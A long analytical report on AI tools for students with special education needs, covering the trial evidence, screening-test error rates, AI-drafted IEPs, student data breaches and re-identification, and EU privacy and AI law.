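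Progress in communication aids is less clear, and the OECD's interviews include more hopes than working examples. Apps such as Proloquo2Go let students who speak little or not at all choose words on a screen, which the device then says aloud. Somebody has to load the relevant vocabulary first, such as the terms for tomorrow's science lesson. A language model could suggest those terms. It could also speed up conversation by building a full sentence from two or three chosen words, but the sentence might not be what the student meant. Rohan Slaughter, whom the OECD interviewed, warned that if developers add language models to these aids without consulting users, the models could also introduce prejudices about disabled people.

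Generative AI has also improved older tools. Interviewees reported that dictation is more accurate and better formatted, and that computer voices sound more natural. Some also thought that assistive technology carries less stigma now that everyone uses chatbots. A student who was once the only one in class with special software may now use the same program as everyone else.

### One student, one history lesson

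Nora, an invented 13-year-old, has dyslexia. When she was eight, a game-based screening test suggested she might have it, and a psychologist confirmed that she did. Her class is studying why the Great Fire of London spread so far in 1666. The students read a passage from Samuel Pepys's diary in which the lord mayor complains that people will not obey him and the fire is moving faster than his men can pull down houses. They then have to write a paragraph about the most important cause, using evidence from the diary.

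| Point in the lesson | What the tool does | What Nora does herself |
|---|---|---|
| Before class | A chatbot drafts a version of the passage in shorter sentences, and the teacher checks it | Nothing yet |
| The teacher explains the background | Captioning software saves a transcript | Listens, asks questions and notes what she wants to hear again |
| Reading the passage | Text-to-speech reads it aloud and highlights each word | Works out what the mayor is complaining about and how Pepys could know |
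| An unfamiliar old expression | A chatbot explains it | Decides whether the explanation fits the sentence |
| Planning the paragraph | Mind-mapping software arranges her notes in a diagram | Chooses a cause and the evidence for it |
| Writing | Dictation software types what she says and corrects the spelling | Composes the sentences and checks the result |
| Review at home | A chatbot writes three multiple-choice questions | Answers from memory and goes back to the diary if unsure |

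The teacher's check matters most at the first step. A chatbot asked for a simple version might write, "The mayor could not stop the fire." This is accurate and easy to read, but it leaves out both of the mayor's reasons (the disobedience and the speed of the fire), so Nora would have no evidence for her paragraph. A better version keeps both reasons and shortens only the sentences around them.

Dictation can also introduce errors that are hard to catch. In many British accents "mayor" sounds like "mare," and if the software picks the wrong one, a spelling checker may not flag it because both are real words. Nora can have her paragraph read back to her to find missing words and clumsy sentences, but this mistake will sound right, so a classmate or the teacher may have to find it.

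Nora practices reading outside this lesson, either by reading aloud to an app like KOBI from texts at her own level or with a specialist teacher. Text-to-speech would defeat the purpose of those sessions. According to the OECD's interviews, examination boards generally make a similar distinction and may let a student with dyslexia use a writing aid in a test of technical knowledge but not in a test of literacy.

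## How strong is the evidence for AI in special education?

Nearly every published study of AI for students with special education needs reports a benefit, but most are small, and few compare the tool properly with ordinary teaching. Some tools probably help, but the evidence is too weak to show how much or which students gain most.

The need for help is better documented. The OECD's TALIS survey found that 45% of lower secondary teachers worked in schools where more than 10% of students had special education needs in 2024, up from 30% in 2018, on average across the OECD systems with data for both years. The share rose by at least 25 percentage points in eight systems, including Australia, France and Italy. These figures count teachers in schools above a threshold, so a school where the share of students with special needs rises from 9% to 11% moves all its teachers into the higher group.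 The OECD also warns that many countries now diagnose more special needs, so some of these students were already in class without a diagnosis.

One teacher in three works in a school whose principal reports a shortage of teachers with the skills to teach students with special needs. The share is at least half in Brazil, Estonia and the Netherlands, but only a tenth in Albania. Bae adds that 43% of teachers feel able to adapt standardized tests for these students, and nearly a quarter report a high need for more training. Software that did part of a specialist's job would be most valuable in schools without specialists, but staff there are also the least able to notice its mistakes.

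### What the trials found

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support students with special education needs*, Linsenmayer concludes that researchers have not yet done rigorous enough studies to know whether most of the tools she reviewed improve learning or well-being. She points to small samples and a lack of randomized and long-term studies. Some makers claim their tools help students with special needs without having studied those students in particular. Most of the AI tools are meant to improve on something that already existed without AI. Schools therefore need to know how much the AI adds, but few studies make that comparison.

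The table shows four of the studies she describes.

| Tool | Participants | Comparison group | Reported result | Link to the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcularis 2.0, math games | 67 students with dyscalculia in grades 2 to 5 | Regular instruction, assigned at random | Larger gains in arithmetic and in placing numbers on a line | Several of the researchers had helped design the first version |
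| DytectiveU, reading games | More than 60 Spanish-speaking students with dyslexia | Professional language training without the games | Faster progress on three literacy tasks | The European Commission, which partly funded the project, published the result |
| Kiwi, a home robot | 17 autistic children | None | All improved in math and 92% in social skills | The developers ran the study |
| ECHOES, a touchscreen garden | 19 autistic children in five British schools | None reported | More spontaneous attempts to communicate | The developers ran the study |

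The Calcularis trial is the strongest of the four. It assigned children at random, and the gains were still there three months later. But the children in the comparison group had only their regular lessons, so the trial doesn't show whether up to 13 weeks of the games would help more than the same amount of extra time with a teacher. The DytectiveU study has a similar weakness, because the games came on top of the training that both groups received.

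The Kiwi result is much harder to interpret because the study had no comparison group. Young children learn some math in a month even without a robot, so it is unclear how much of their progress came from using one. In the ECHOES study, the children came to respond more to the adult than to the character on the screen, which leaves open how much the software contributed.

Developers usually have to run the first study of a new tool themselves, since nobody else has it. They also choose the tests and know how to use the tool well. An independent team working with ordinary teachers may find smaller gains.

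### What the reviews add

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities* (Paglialunga and Melogno, 2025) examined 11 studies, most of them on dyslexia, with 3,033 participants. All 11 reported positive results. Paglialunga and Melogno call this statistically improbable and suspect that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. They rated none of the studies as having a low risk of bias. They also found almost no long-term follow-up, so it is unclear whether the students kept their new skills or came to depend on the software.

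A newer review covers more kinds of disability and reports a very large benefit. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities*, pooled 16 studies and found an average effect size of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.58). That is twice the effect of the Harvard physics tutor and almost four times that of Medly in English schools. It is possible that AI helps disabled students far more than others, but weak study designs are a likelier explanation:

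- Only one of the 16 studies was a randomized controlled trial, and four had no comparison group.
- Ten failed the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US program that rates education research, and the other six met them only with reservations.
- Researchers delivered the lessons in nine studies, and teachers in only three.
- In one study, the students used the tool for four minutes in total. Another mentioned only an "AI strategy" and did not describe the system.

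The only randomized trial tested glasses that help autistic children recognize emotions, with 71 children at home. It is one of two studies in which parents or other caregivers ran the sessions. The average effect in those two studies was 0.41, compared with about 1.6 in studies where researchers or teachers ran the sessions. The difference may be due to chance, since only two studies used caregivers, or to less consistent use at home. It would also appear if better study designs and more ordinary conditions produce smaller effects.

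Park and colleagues see no sign of publication bias. They calculate that it would take 26,220 missing studies to make their result statistically insignificant. But that number depends heavily on the size of the reported effects, so if poor designs inflated the effects, they inflated the number too. Paglialunga and Melogno's suspicion is more convincing.

The two reviews are also not independent, because at least three studies appear in both. One of them, by Samuelsson, tested an AI system for practicing arithmetic. Paglialunga and Melogno report an effect size of 0.80 for students in general and 1.63 for those with math learning disabilities. But Samuelsson formed the second group from students who scored in the bottom quarter on a first test, without requiring a formal diagnosis. Some students score low because they had a bad day, and do better next time without help. A well-matched comparison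 group can correct for this, but the study is one of the ten that failed the clearinghouse's standards.

Better studies are becoming more common. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a 2026 review, found 24 randomized trials for people with neurodevelopmental and cognitive disorders, about 17 of them published since 2024. The review covers a wider field than special education, and Park and colleagues' search ended in October 2025, which helps explain why they found only one such trial.

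### Why most of the children a good test flags may not have the condition

Sensitivity is the share of children with a condition whom a screening test flags, and specificity is the share of children without it whom the test does not flag. Suppose a dyscalculia test scores 90% on both, and a school district gives it to 1,000 children. Linsenmayer cites an estimate that dyscalculia affects up to 7% of people, so assume that 70 of the children have it.

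| | Have dyscalculia | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 93 | 156 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 837 | 844 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of the 156 children the test flags, only 63 have dyscalculia, or about 40%. Children without the condition outnumber those with it by 13 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces more flags than a 90% success rate in the small group. In general:

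Share of flagged children who have the condition = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of all tested children who have the condition. If it were 20%, about 69% of the children flagged by the same test would have the condition, and if it were 2%, about 16% would. Developers often test their tools on a group in which the condition is common. In the study behind the handwriting app Dynamilis, for example, 19% of the children had dysgraphia. A tool that looks reliable in such a group will be wrong about a larger share of the children it flags in a whole school if the condition is rarer there.

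A single accuracy figure can also mislead. In the example, a program that never flagged anyone would classify 93% of the children correctly but find none of those who need help. Linsenmayer reports a reliability of 80% for Dytective, a screening test for dyslexia. If this means that the test correctly classifies 80% of children with dyslexia and 80% of those without it, and 15% of children have dyslexia, it would flag 120 children in 1,000 correctly and 170 wrongly.

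A school should therefore not label a child based on a screening result alone. The label can lower teachers' expectations and stay in the child's file after a specialist has ruled the condition out. Software trained on past diagnoses may also repeat the mistakes in them. American research that Linsenmayer cites finds that doctors often miss or misdiagnose ADHD in women and minorities, while the youngest children in a class are more likely to get the diagnosis.

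The same test is useful as a first step because it cuts the number of children a specialist has to see from 1,000 to 156. If the specialist's assessment is also 90% sensitive and specific, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, it will correctly diagnose 57 children and wrongly diagnose 9, so about 86% of the diagnoses will be right. The two steps together miss 13 of the 70 children with dyscalculia, so a teacher or parent who still sees a problem after a negative result should be able to ask for an assessment anyway.

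The harm from a false alarm depends on what the school does next. A few weeks of extra number games will do little harm to a child who didn't need them, but a move to a separate class could do a lot. Where specialists are scarce, the 93 unnecessary referrals also lengthen the wait for the other 63 children.

### Errors that fall on disabled students in particular

When speech recognition mishears a student with atypical speech, the consequences depend on the task. In dictation, a student who reads well can correct most of the wrong words. But an app that listens to a child reading aloud may count its own error as the child's mistake. If a child reads "rabbit" correctly but pronounces it "wabbit", the app could respond with easier texts.

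Linsenmayer warns that bias against students with irregular speech or atypical behavior can lead to wrong predictions about what they need. She adds that research on algorithmic bias pays too little attention to students with special needs. Before buying an AI tool that makes these predictions, a school should ask for error rates among children who speak like its own students, since an average for all children may hide a high error rate for a small group. The team behind the AI Screener plans to train it on speech from children of different cultural and linguistic backgrounds and to check its results against those of specialists.

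AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a chatbot wrote a piece of text, may wrongly flag the work of disabled students. *Hand in Hand*, a survey report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), describes the growing role of detectors in cheating cases, but its figures on them don't separate disabled students from others. A student with dyslexia may have permission to use dictation, word prediction or grammar correction, and software that smooths out a sentence can make it look machine-written. Some students also naturally write in an unusually formal or repetitive way, which a detector may mistake for a chatbot's writing.

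Even a low error rate adds up. Suppose a student hands in 40 pieces of honest work over a year, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of such work, with each error independent of the others. The chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the error rate were 3% for students who use writing aids, the chance would be about 70%. These hypothetical rates show why a school shouldn't treat a flag as proof. Earlier drafts and a conversation about the text are better evidence, and a written list of the aids each student may use would prevent some disputes.

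General-purpose chatbots can also give weak advice about autistic students. Linsenmayer notes that their training data include inaccurate material and methods unsupported by evidence, and that teachers may not check the sources a chatbot cites. Suppose a teacher asks for a goal for an autistic student who avoids group work, and the chatbot suggests making eye contact for ten seconds at a time. This goal sounds professional and is easy to measure, but many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable, and it would not help him contribute to the group. A better goal might let him choose a role and share his ideas in writing first.

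The first suggestion is an example of what Linsenmayer calls techno-ableism, the assumption that technology should make disabled people look and act like everyone else. One way to improve the advice is to restrict the source material. The Learning Engineering Virtual Institute, an American research program, is developing a chatbot about early reading difficulties that relies mainly on research vetted by the What Works Clearinghouse. Early user feedback is positive, but it is not evidence that children read better.

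### AI-drafted education programs in the United States

American teachers also use AI to help write individualized education programs (IEPs), which federal law requires for every student in special education. An IEP is a legally binding document that sets yearly goals and lists the services the school will provide, and teachers and parents are supposed to write it together. According to Government Technology, IEPs covered 7.5 million students, or 15% of public school enrollment, in 2022–23, and one can run to 50 pages.

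In CDT's survey, 57% of special education teachers had used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in 2024–25, up from 39% a year earlier. A 504 plan sets out accommodations for a student with disabilities under a separate law from the one that covers IEPs. About three in ten teachers had used AI to find trends in a student's progress, to summarize a plan or to choose accommodations. K-12 Dive reports that 21% had used it to write only the narrative part of a plan and 15% to write a whole plan.

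The increase is too large to be due to sampling error alone, but Laird and colleagues also changed the question. In the first year they asked about ChatGPT and other generative AI, and in the second about AI in general, which may explain some of the rise. The 15% is about 40 of the 275 teachers surveyed. NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026) describes these teachers as relying entirely on AI, but a teacher who had AI write a full draft once and then rewrote half of it could have given the same answer.

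NPR's main example is Mary Acebu, a special education teacher in California. She used to spend about 45 minutes writing three or four goals for a student, searching a binder for the matching state standards. She now uses chatbots she set up with those standards, and she checks everything they produce. She says this leaves more time for students, including an eighth grader who has learned to read since he joined her class. However, his progress can't be credited to the software. Acebu also has a doctorate in instructional technology, which few of her colleagues will have.

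According to NPR, research at the University of Virginia and the University of Central Florida has found that teachers who use AI appropriately can write IEPs at least as good as those they write without it. This is the most relevant evidence for the practice, but it concerns only the quality of the document, and a well-written plan helps a student only if the school carries it out.

Objections listed by Education Week (2025) include bias from training texts that poorly reflect disabled people's lives, breaches of student privacy, and invented or misrepresented studies. CDT argues that an AI-generated plan based on little information about the student and barely edited by the teacher would probably break the law, which requires an individual plan. Ariana Aboulafia of CDT told NPR that tools built on pattern recognition are "to a certain extent, inherently incompatible" with that requirement.

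Aboulafia's argument goes too far if it means that teachers can't use AI at all. Teachers copied goals from templates long before chatbots existed, so the fair comparison is with the plans that overworked teachers write without AI. But her concern is a good reason to check whether each goal is specific to the student. "The student will improve reading comprehension by 10%" could go into thousands of IEPs, unlike a goal based on one student's habit of guessing long words from their first letters. A chatbot needs more information about the student to write a specific goal, which increases the privacy risk.

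How a school uses the draft also matters. Parents who are handed a polished 30-page document at a meeting may feel that the school has already decided. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities* advises schools to tell families when AI helped with an IEP and leaves final decisions to the team. That is sensible, but parents will find it easier to change a plan if they see the proposed goals before the document is finished.

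### What disabled students and their organizations want

Among those CDT asked, 63% of students with an IEP or 504 plan and 64% of parents of such students thought it was a good idea to use AI for these plans. These students also use chatbots more than their classmates do and worry more about AI.

| Share of students who | With an IEP or 504 plan | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Have back-and-forth conversations with AI | 73% | 63% |
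| Have them at least once a week | 50% | 30% |
| Feel less connected to their teacher when the class uses AI | 57% | 46% |
| Worry that an AI tool will treat them unfairly | 39% | 25% |

The two findings are compatible. A student may depend on a chatbot to understand a textbook and therefore have more to lose if the chatbot works badly or the school bans it.

The survey may not represent disabled students well. About 38% of the high school students surveyed said they had an IEP or a 504 plan, while 15% of public school students have an IEP. The 504 plans explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The survey was also online, so some students with severe disabilities could not have completed it.

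The Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) is based on two meetings of disabled students, parents, disability rights advocates, school staff and technology companies. The alliance calls AI tools essential "ramps" and wants schools to focus more on access than on restrictions, and to give students and families real power over decisions instead of only consulting them. It states that 73% of students with disabilities use AI for school-related tasks, but this figure comes from CDT and covers conversations with AI for any purpose.

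Parents of children with intellectual and developmental disabilities expressed similar hopes in a 2024 survey for the Special Olympics, according to Education Week (2024). They and the teachers surveyed expected AI to make classrooms more inclusive, but worried that it would reduce human contact and that poorer schools would fall behind. The survey covered 500 parents and 200 teachers, but no students.

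## What do AI tools record about students, and what harm can follow?

AI tools can record everything a student types, says or uploads, how long each answer takes, and any inferences the software makes from this data. Most of the documented harm has come from ordinary school software, which holds similar records and has been in schools much longer. Hackers have stolen such records, a company has used them for advertising, and a sheriff's office in Florida has used them to list children who might become criminals.

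The Outlook says little about what AI tools record or the harm that can follow. On its web page for the book, the OECD asks governments to set "clear expectations on privacy" in a sentence that also covers safety, bias testing, age-appropriateness and transparency. The OECD also recommends tools that let teachers monitor students' interactions with AI. This would create more records, because no teacher can watch 25 screens at once, so the tool would have to keep the conversations or at least a summary of them.

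### One student, two tools

Nora, the invented 13-year-old with dyslexia, practices fractions in a tutoring app that her school bought. In the evening she asks a general-purpose chatbot for help, using her own account. The table shows a typical case, but companies' terms differ and change often.

| | Tutoring app from the school | Chatbot on a personal account |
|---|---|---|
| What Nora enters | Answers, requests for hints, messages to the tutor | Homework questions, photos of worksheets, anything else on her mind |
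| What the software adds | Time per answer, number of attempts, login times | Time, device, approximate location |
| What it can infer | Mastery of each skill, guessing, a possible reading difficulty | Writing level, interests, mood, a disability |
| Where the data go | The app company, its cloud host and often a language model company | The chatbot company and its contractors |
| Who can read them | Her teacher, school administrators, some company staff | Anyone with her password, some company staff |
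| Whether they train models | Depends on the school's contract | Often yes, unless she changes a setting |
| How long they stay | Often until the contract ends or the school asks for deletion | Often until she deletes them, and then some weeks longer |

When Nora types "can u read it to me", the app may send her message and the recent conversation to another company's language model, which writes the reply. Some developers, including the makers of Tutor CoPilot, remove names first. But Nora could still be identified if she writes that she is the only one in her class who goes to Mrs. Lee for reading.

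The chatbot has no access to her school file, but she may tell it more about herself. To get a useful answer, she might explain that she has dyslexia and needs short sentences. She might also mention that she is dreading tomorrow's presentation, and the software could infer her mood from that. In 2025, OpenAI's default settings allowed it to train models on chats from personal accounts, but not on chats from its school and business accounts. Researchers have got language models to repeat names and phone numbers from their training text, even though a trained model doesn't keep that text as files.

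Deleting a conversation with an AI tool doesn't always erase it. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. The order applied to new chats until late September. If a student deleted a conversation about her health that summer, OpenAI may have kept it without her knowing.

Even specialists can find it hard to learn what data a company stores. In 2024, SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, published an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. SURF rated the lack of transparency about what personal data the tool collects and stores as a high risk, according to the OECD's interviews on neurodivergent learners in vocational training. It first advised institutions not to use Copilot. In 2025, after Microsoft had resolved some of the problems, SURF advised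 using the tool with caution.

Personal accounts are common where institutions provide no alternative. Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal* cites a 2025 UNESCO survey in which only 19% of higher education institutions had a formal AI policy. At the others, students and staff often rely on free consumer tools that the university cannot control.

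### Why better personalization usually asks for more data

Suppose the app finds that Nora gets 18 of 20 plain calculations right but only 11 of 20 word problems. She may not know which operation to use, or she may have trouble reading the text. To find out, the app can read the next 20 word problems aloud. If she gets 17 right, reading is the more likely obstacle, and the app can leave the audio on and stop sending her back to easier fractions.

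This is good teaching, and it required 60 answers and a record of how the app presented each question. It also gave the company evidence that a particular girl probably has a reading disability, even if nobody had told the company about her diagnosis.

More answers make such conclusions more reliable, but each additional answer helps less. If Nora's true success rate on word problems is 55%, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about 11 percentage points. With 80 answers it is about 6 points, and with 320 about 3. The company needs four times as much data to halve the error. Since Nora is also learning, including her answers from two years ago may make the estimate worse.

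Bayesian knowledge tracing needs even less history, because its formula uses only the latest estimate of mastery and the next answer. The app could delete all of Nora's earlier answers and still choose the same next task. But companies use many students' answers to set the guess, slip and learning rates, and can also use them to develop new products. The needs of the student who produced a record therefore don't always justify keeping it. The case for keeping records is better for tutors based on language models, which rely on transcripts or summaries of earlier sessions.

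Disability data are often the most useful because they change what a good lesson looks like. For example, a slow answer from a student with dyslexia may not reflect her ability in mathematics. These data are also among the most harmful if they leak, because a student can't change her dyslexia the way she could change a stolen password. Two people the OECD interviewed, Nasser Siabi and Marius Frank, warned that permanent records of this kind could later lead to discrimination in education, employment or health insurance. They gave no documented case, but the warning is plausible because such discrimination is hard to detect, since applicants who don't get an interview rarely learn why.

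In vocational training, schools, training centers and employers share data about apprentices, and it is often unclear which of them is responsible for protecting it. A note that an apprentice needs written instructions could help a supervisor explain a task, but the same supervisor may later decide whether to hire the apprentice and could count the note against them.

### Stolen records

In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen login to copy records from PowerSchool, an American company whose software manages enrollment, grades and other student data. US prosecutors said the breach affected more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Some records included Social Security numbers and medical information. PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for a promise to delete the data, but in May 2025 extortionists contacted individual school districts with samples of it.

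A larger breach followed in spring 2026, when the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into Canvas, a platform that schools and universities use for coursework and messages. A listing in Wisconsin puts the number of affected users at 275 million, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). That is nearly 80% of all the people counted in the American breach notices the organization collected for the first half of the year. Instructure, which owns Canvas, said on May 2 that it had contained the incident. Five days later the hackers put a ransom message on the platform and the company shut it down, just before final exams at many universities.

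Instructure also paid a ransom, according to The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation*. The company said it had received digital confirmation that the hackers destroyed the data, but admitted that there is "never complete certainty when dealing with cyber criminals." After what happened to PowerSchool's customers, schools have good reason to doubt such promises.

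PowerSchool held more official records, but the Canvas theft better indicates what a breach of an AI tutor might expose, because a private message to a teacher is more like a chatbot conversation than an enrollment record is. The stolen data included names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages among users, according to a company statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) explains that Instructure confirmed only in September that the breach involved messages from 2019 to May 2026. The university has contacted a small number of students whose messages may put them at greater risk of identity theft. It also reminds students not to send health information through Canvas, presumably because some had done so to explain why they needed more time for an assignment.

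The clearest case involving disability is a theft from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs California's school tests, described in *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026). Between May 22 and September 18, 2026, hackers copied records that included each student's main type of disability and testing accommodations, along with names, home addresses and birth dates. ETS needed the disability data to provide accommodations such as extra time or a text in Braille.

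The breach covers everyone enrolled in the state's public schools since 2023, and former students as far back as 2006 if they never confirmed that they had moved to another school. Someone who dropped out at 17 in 2006 is now about 37, and a prospective employer could, in principle, look up a childhood diagnosis. By October, ETS had found no sign that the data were public.

Other thefts in 2026 were smaller. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach* that an August attack on a supplier of school software affected more than 3 million staff and students, up from the 1.3 million suggested by earlier state filings. In Bristol, hackers took 320,000 files from the council's school network and published them online, according to Tes' *Cyberattack leads to online leak of schools’ data* (2026).

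None of these thefts was from an AI tutor, but they show that companies and public bodies that serve many schools often fail to protect student data. An AI company that signs up thousands of schools becomes the same kind of target.

### Commercial reuse and re-identification

Companies can also misuse data they collected with a school's permission. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, a classroom platform, of collecting children's data without parental consent and using it for advertising. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, but the commission suspended payment because the company could not afford it. Edmodo had already closed its US service, so the case did little to help students whose data it had used.

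In an OECD interview, Janus Asko of EyeJustRead, a small educational technology company, fears that competition could push firms like his to sell their models or their users' data to larger AI developers. Such a firm may have promised in good faith to use recordings of struggling readers only to help them read, but a buyer might want the recordings to improve a voice assistant.

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district introduced an AI chatbot called Ed, made by the startup AllHere, which ran out of money within months. A former AllHere engineer told *The 74*, an education news site, that the chatbot had shared students' personal information with other companies when it didn't need to and had sent requests to servers abroad. These are one insider's allegations, and no student is known to have been harmed. But the collapse also showed that schools should ask any startup who gets the data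 if the company fails before they sign a contract.

Even when companies share only data without names, which they often call anonymous, a combination of ordinary facts can identify a student. Suppose Nora's district has 10,000 students in 13 grades, or about 770 per grade, of whom about 385 are girls. If 2% of students speak her family's language at home, about 8 girls in her grade would match, and if 5% of students have her type of disability, the expected number of matches falls to 0.4. A nameless record with all four facts is very probably hers, assuming the facts are unrelated to each other.

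Unusual students are the easiest to identify from their data. The vocational report quotes a warning from earlier OECD research that "current privacy protections don't work if you are highly unique." Chat transcripts make identification even easier because students mention teachers, pets, illnesses and football clubs.

In 2014, Harvard and MIT published records from their free online courses after removing names and making some details less exact. In 2022, the computer scientist Aloni Cohen identified three of the students by matching their records to their LinkedIn profiles. Each had failed to finish a course, which they might not want an employer to know. Three people is a tiny share of the several hundred thousand in the data, but Cohen was just showing that the method worked, and he used only public profiles.

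### When students know that someone is watching

American schools use programs such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts for signs of suicide, violence or bullying. Many parents support the practice because an alert may save a life. In 2025 reporters from *The Seattle Times* and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring. They received nearly 3,500 student documents that the system had collected and the district had failed to redact, including writing about depression and heartbreak.

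Monitoring can also change what students write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 58% of students agreed that they don't share their true thoughts or ideas because they know they are monitored online. The figure is self-reported, and some of what students hold back may be insults or jokes about violence. But a student who thinks her teacher will read every message she sends an AI tutor may also not admit that she has misunderstood the same thing for the third time, and the tutor will then overestimate what she knows.

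Wearable devices would record far more. Robert McLaren told the OECD that AI-enabled wearables and augmented-reality tools can capture how a person works, where they are and what they are doing, whether or not anyone intends it. A neurodivergent apprentice who needs smart glasses to follow a sequence of steps would produce a detailed record of every pause and mistake. His colleagues' mistakes would go unnoticed, so an employer comparing them could wrongly conclude that he makes more. Geena Vabulas noted that these devices also record other people. A trainee who wears smart glasses in a care home, for example, also records the patients.

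### Labels that follow a student

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, combined school grades and attendance with child welfare and police records to list students who might "fall into a life of crime." The *Tampa Bay Times* revealed the list in 2020 and reported that it had about 420 names. The office didn't tell the children or their parents. It used a scoring system rather than modern AI, but the case shows how records kept to help struggling students can lead police to treat them as suspects.

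Predictions also become labels when schools treat them as facts. Wisconsin has used software to predict which middle school students will not graduate on time. In 2023 the news organization *The Markup* found that nearly three-quarters of these predictions were wrong, and that false alarms were much more common for Black students than for white students. Many false alarms are expected when most students graduate, as with the screening tests described earlier. But a teacher who sees only "high risk" next to a student's name on the first day of school may not know how often that label is wrong.

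Generative AI can produce labels that are harder to spot because they look like ordinary sentences. An AI tutor that summarizes each session might write that Nora "gives up quickly on long texts." If next year's tutor starts from that summary, it may offer her only short texts, leaving her no chance to show that she can persist with longer ones. Her parents could more easily question a wrong test score, because it has a number and a date.

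### Are schools a testing ground for AI companies?

Some critics trace many of these problems to technology companies' need for users and data, both of which schools supply. Education International's *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026) applies this criticism to the international bodies that advise schools. In it, Susan Robertson and Michele Martini examine two UNESCO frameworks on AI skills, one for students and one for teachers, and a third by the OECD and the European Commission. They ask whether such frameworks protect students or promote more AI use "to feed the machine with more and more data traces."

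The OECD's role matters to them because its framework is meant to inform a test of media and AI literacy in PISA 2029. Governments care about their PISA rankings, so a test of AI skills could lead schools to use more AI. Colm McNamee, who was interviewed for the OECD's own vocational report, quoted the saying about free services that "if something is free, you're the product."

The criticism fits free chatbots best, since students who use them at home can supply training data without their school's agreement. It is less convincing against the frameworks, because a study of policy documents can't show what a company did with anyone's data, and a class can learn how a chatbot works from one account on the teacher's screen. Testing in schools isn't wrong in itself either. The trials of LearnLM and Medly tested commercial products on children, but without such trials schools would know even less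 about which tools help. The objection to testing is much stronger when a company changes a product while children are using it, without asking their parents or publishing the results.

Companies reply that they offer separate versions for schools and do not train their models on what students write there. Microsoft's dealings with SURF suggest that a large customer can also get a company to improve its product. Others think the damage from breaches is smaller than the headlines imply. The Canvas theft reached about 160 British universities but seems to have done limited harm, according to *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026). But that assessment dates from June, three months before the University of Melbourne got confirmation that seven years of messages were involved.

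People who work with disabled students make the best argument against very strict limits. David Banes told the OECD that people who depend on AI to take part in training or work may reasonably accept more privacy risk than others. Rules based on what suits most students could deprive the rest of tools they need, so he wants neurodivergent people to have a say in those rules. Vabulas described staff who avoid useful technology because they are unsure whether a learner can legally consent to data processing, or whether a parent or carer may consent on the learner's behalf.

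These replies deal with training and overcautious rules better than with theft. A promise not to train on Nora's messages does not protect them if hackers copy the server, and schools had chosen and paid for both Canvas and PowerSchool. The amount of data a tool keeps therefore matters as much as the company's intentions. Vabulas recommends tools that collect no personal data, such as Goblin Tools. But such a tool can't remember Nora, so she has to ask for short sentences every time.

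## Which rules protect student data, and do they work?

The OECD advises governments to set clear expectations on privacy, but this advice is not binding, and companies face no penalty for falling short of it. The OECD also doesn't specify how long a company may keep a child's messages or who should check that it complies. Binding laws in the EU and the United States settle some of these questions and forbid many harmful uses of student data. However, authorities often act years after the harm, and schools have to do much of the checking themselves.

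### Data protection law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. When a school in the EU buys a tutoring app, the school is normally the controller. The app company is its processor and may use the data only on the school's instructions.

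The school needs a legal basis for using the data. For a state school, this is usually its public task of teaching, not the parents' consent. The school must tell families what it collects, sign a contract with the company and, if the use is risky, assess the risks in writing beforehand. If the company trains models on students' answers for its own purposes, it also becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis.

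The GDPR forbids organizations to use health data, including data about disabilities, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A formal diagnosis of dyslexia would normally count as health data. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly can also qualify for this protection. It is unsettled how far that ruling applies when a tutoring app analyzes the answers of Nora, the invented 13-year-old in the earlier examples, and concludes that she probably has dyslexia.

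### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that depend on what a system is for. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding on admission or assigning students to schools
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers their learning
- assessing what level of education a student should receive
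- detecting forbidden behavior during tests

An app that estimates Nora's mastery of fractions and picks her next task fits the second description closely. A chatbot that shortens a history text for her teacher probably fits none of them. The law exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, so many adaptive tutors may not qualify for the exemption.

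Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Schools must follow the instructions for use, keep the system's logs and assign someone to oversee it. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Students will be able to ask for an explanation of individual decisions. Most violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

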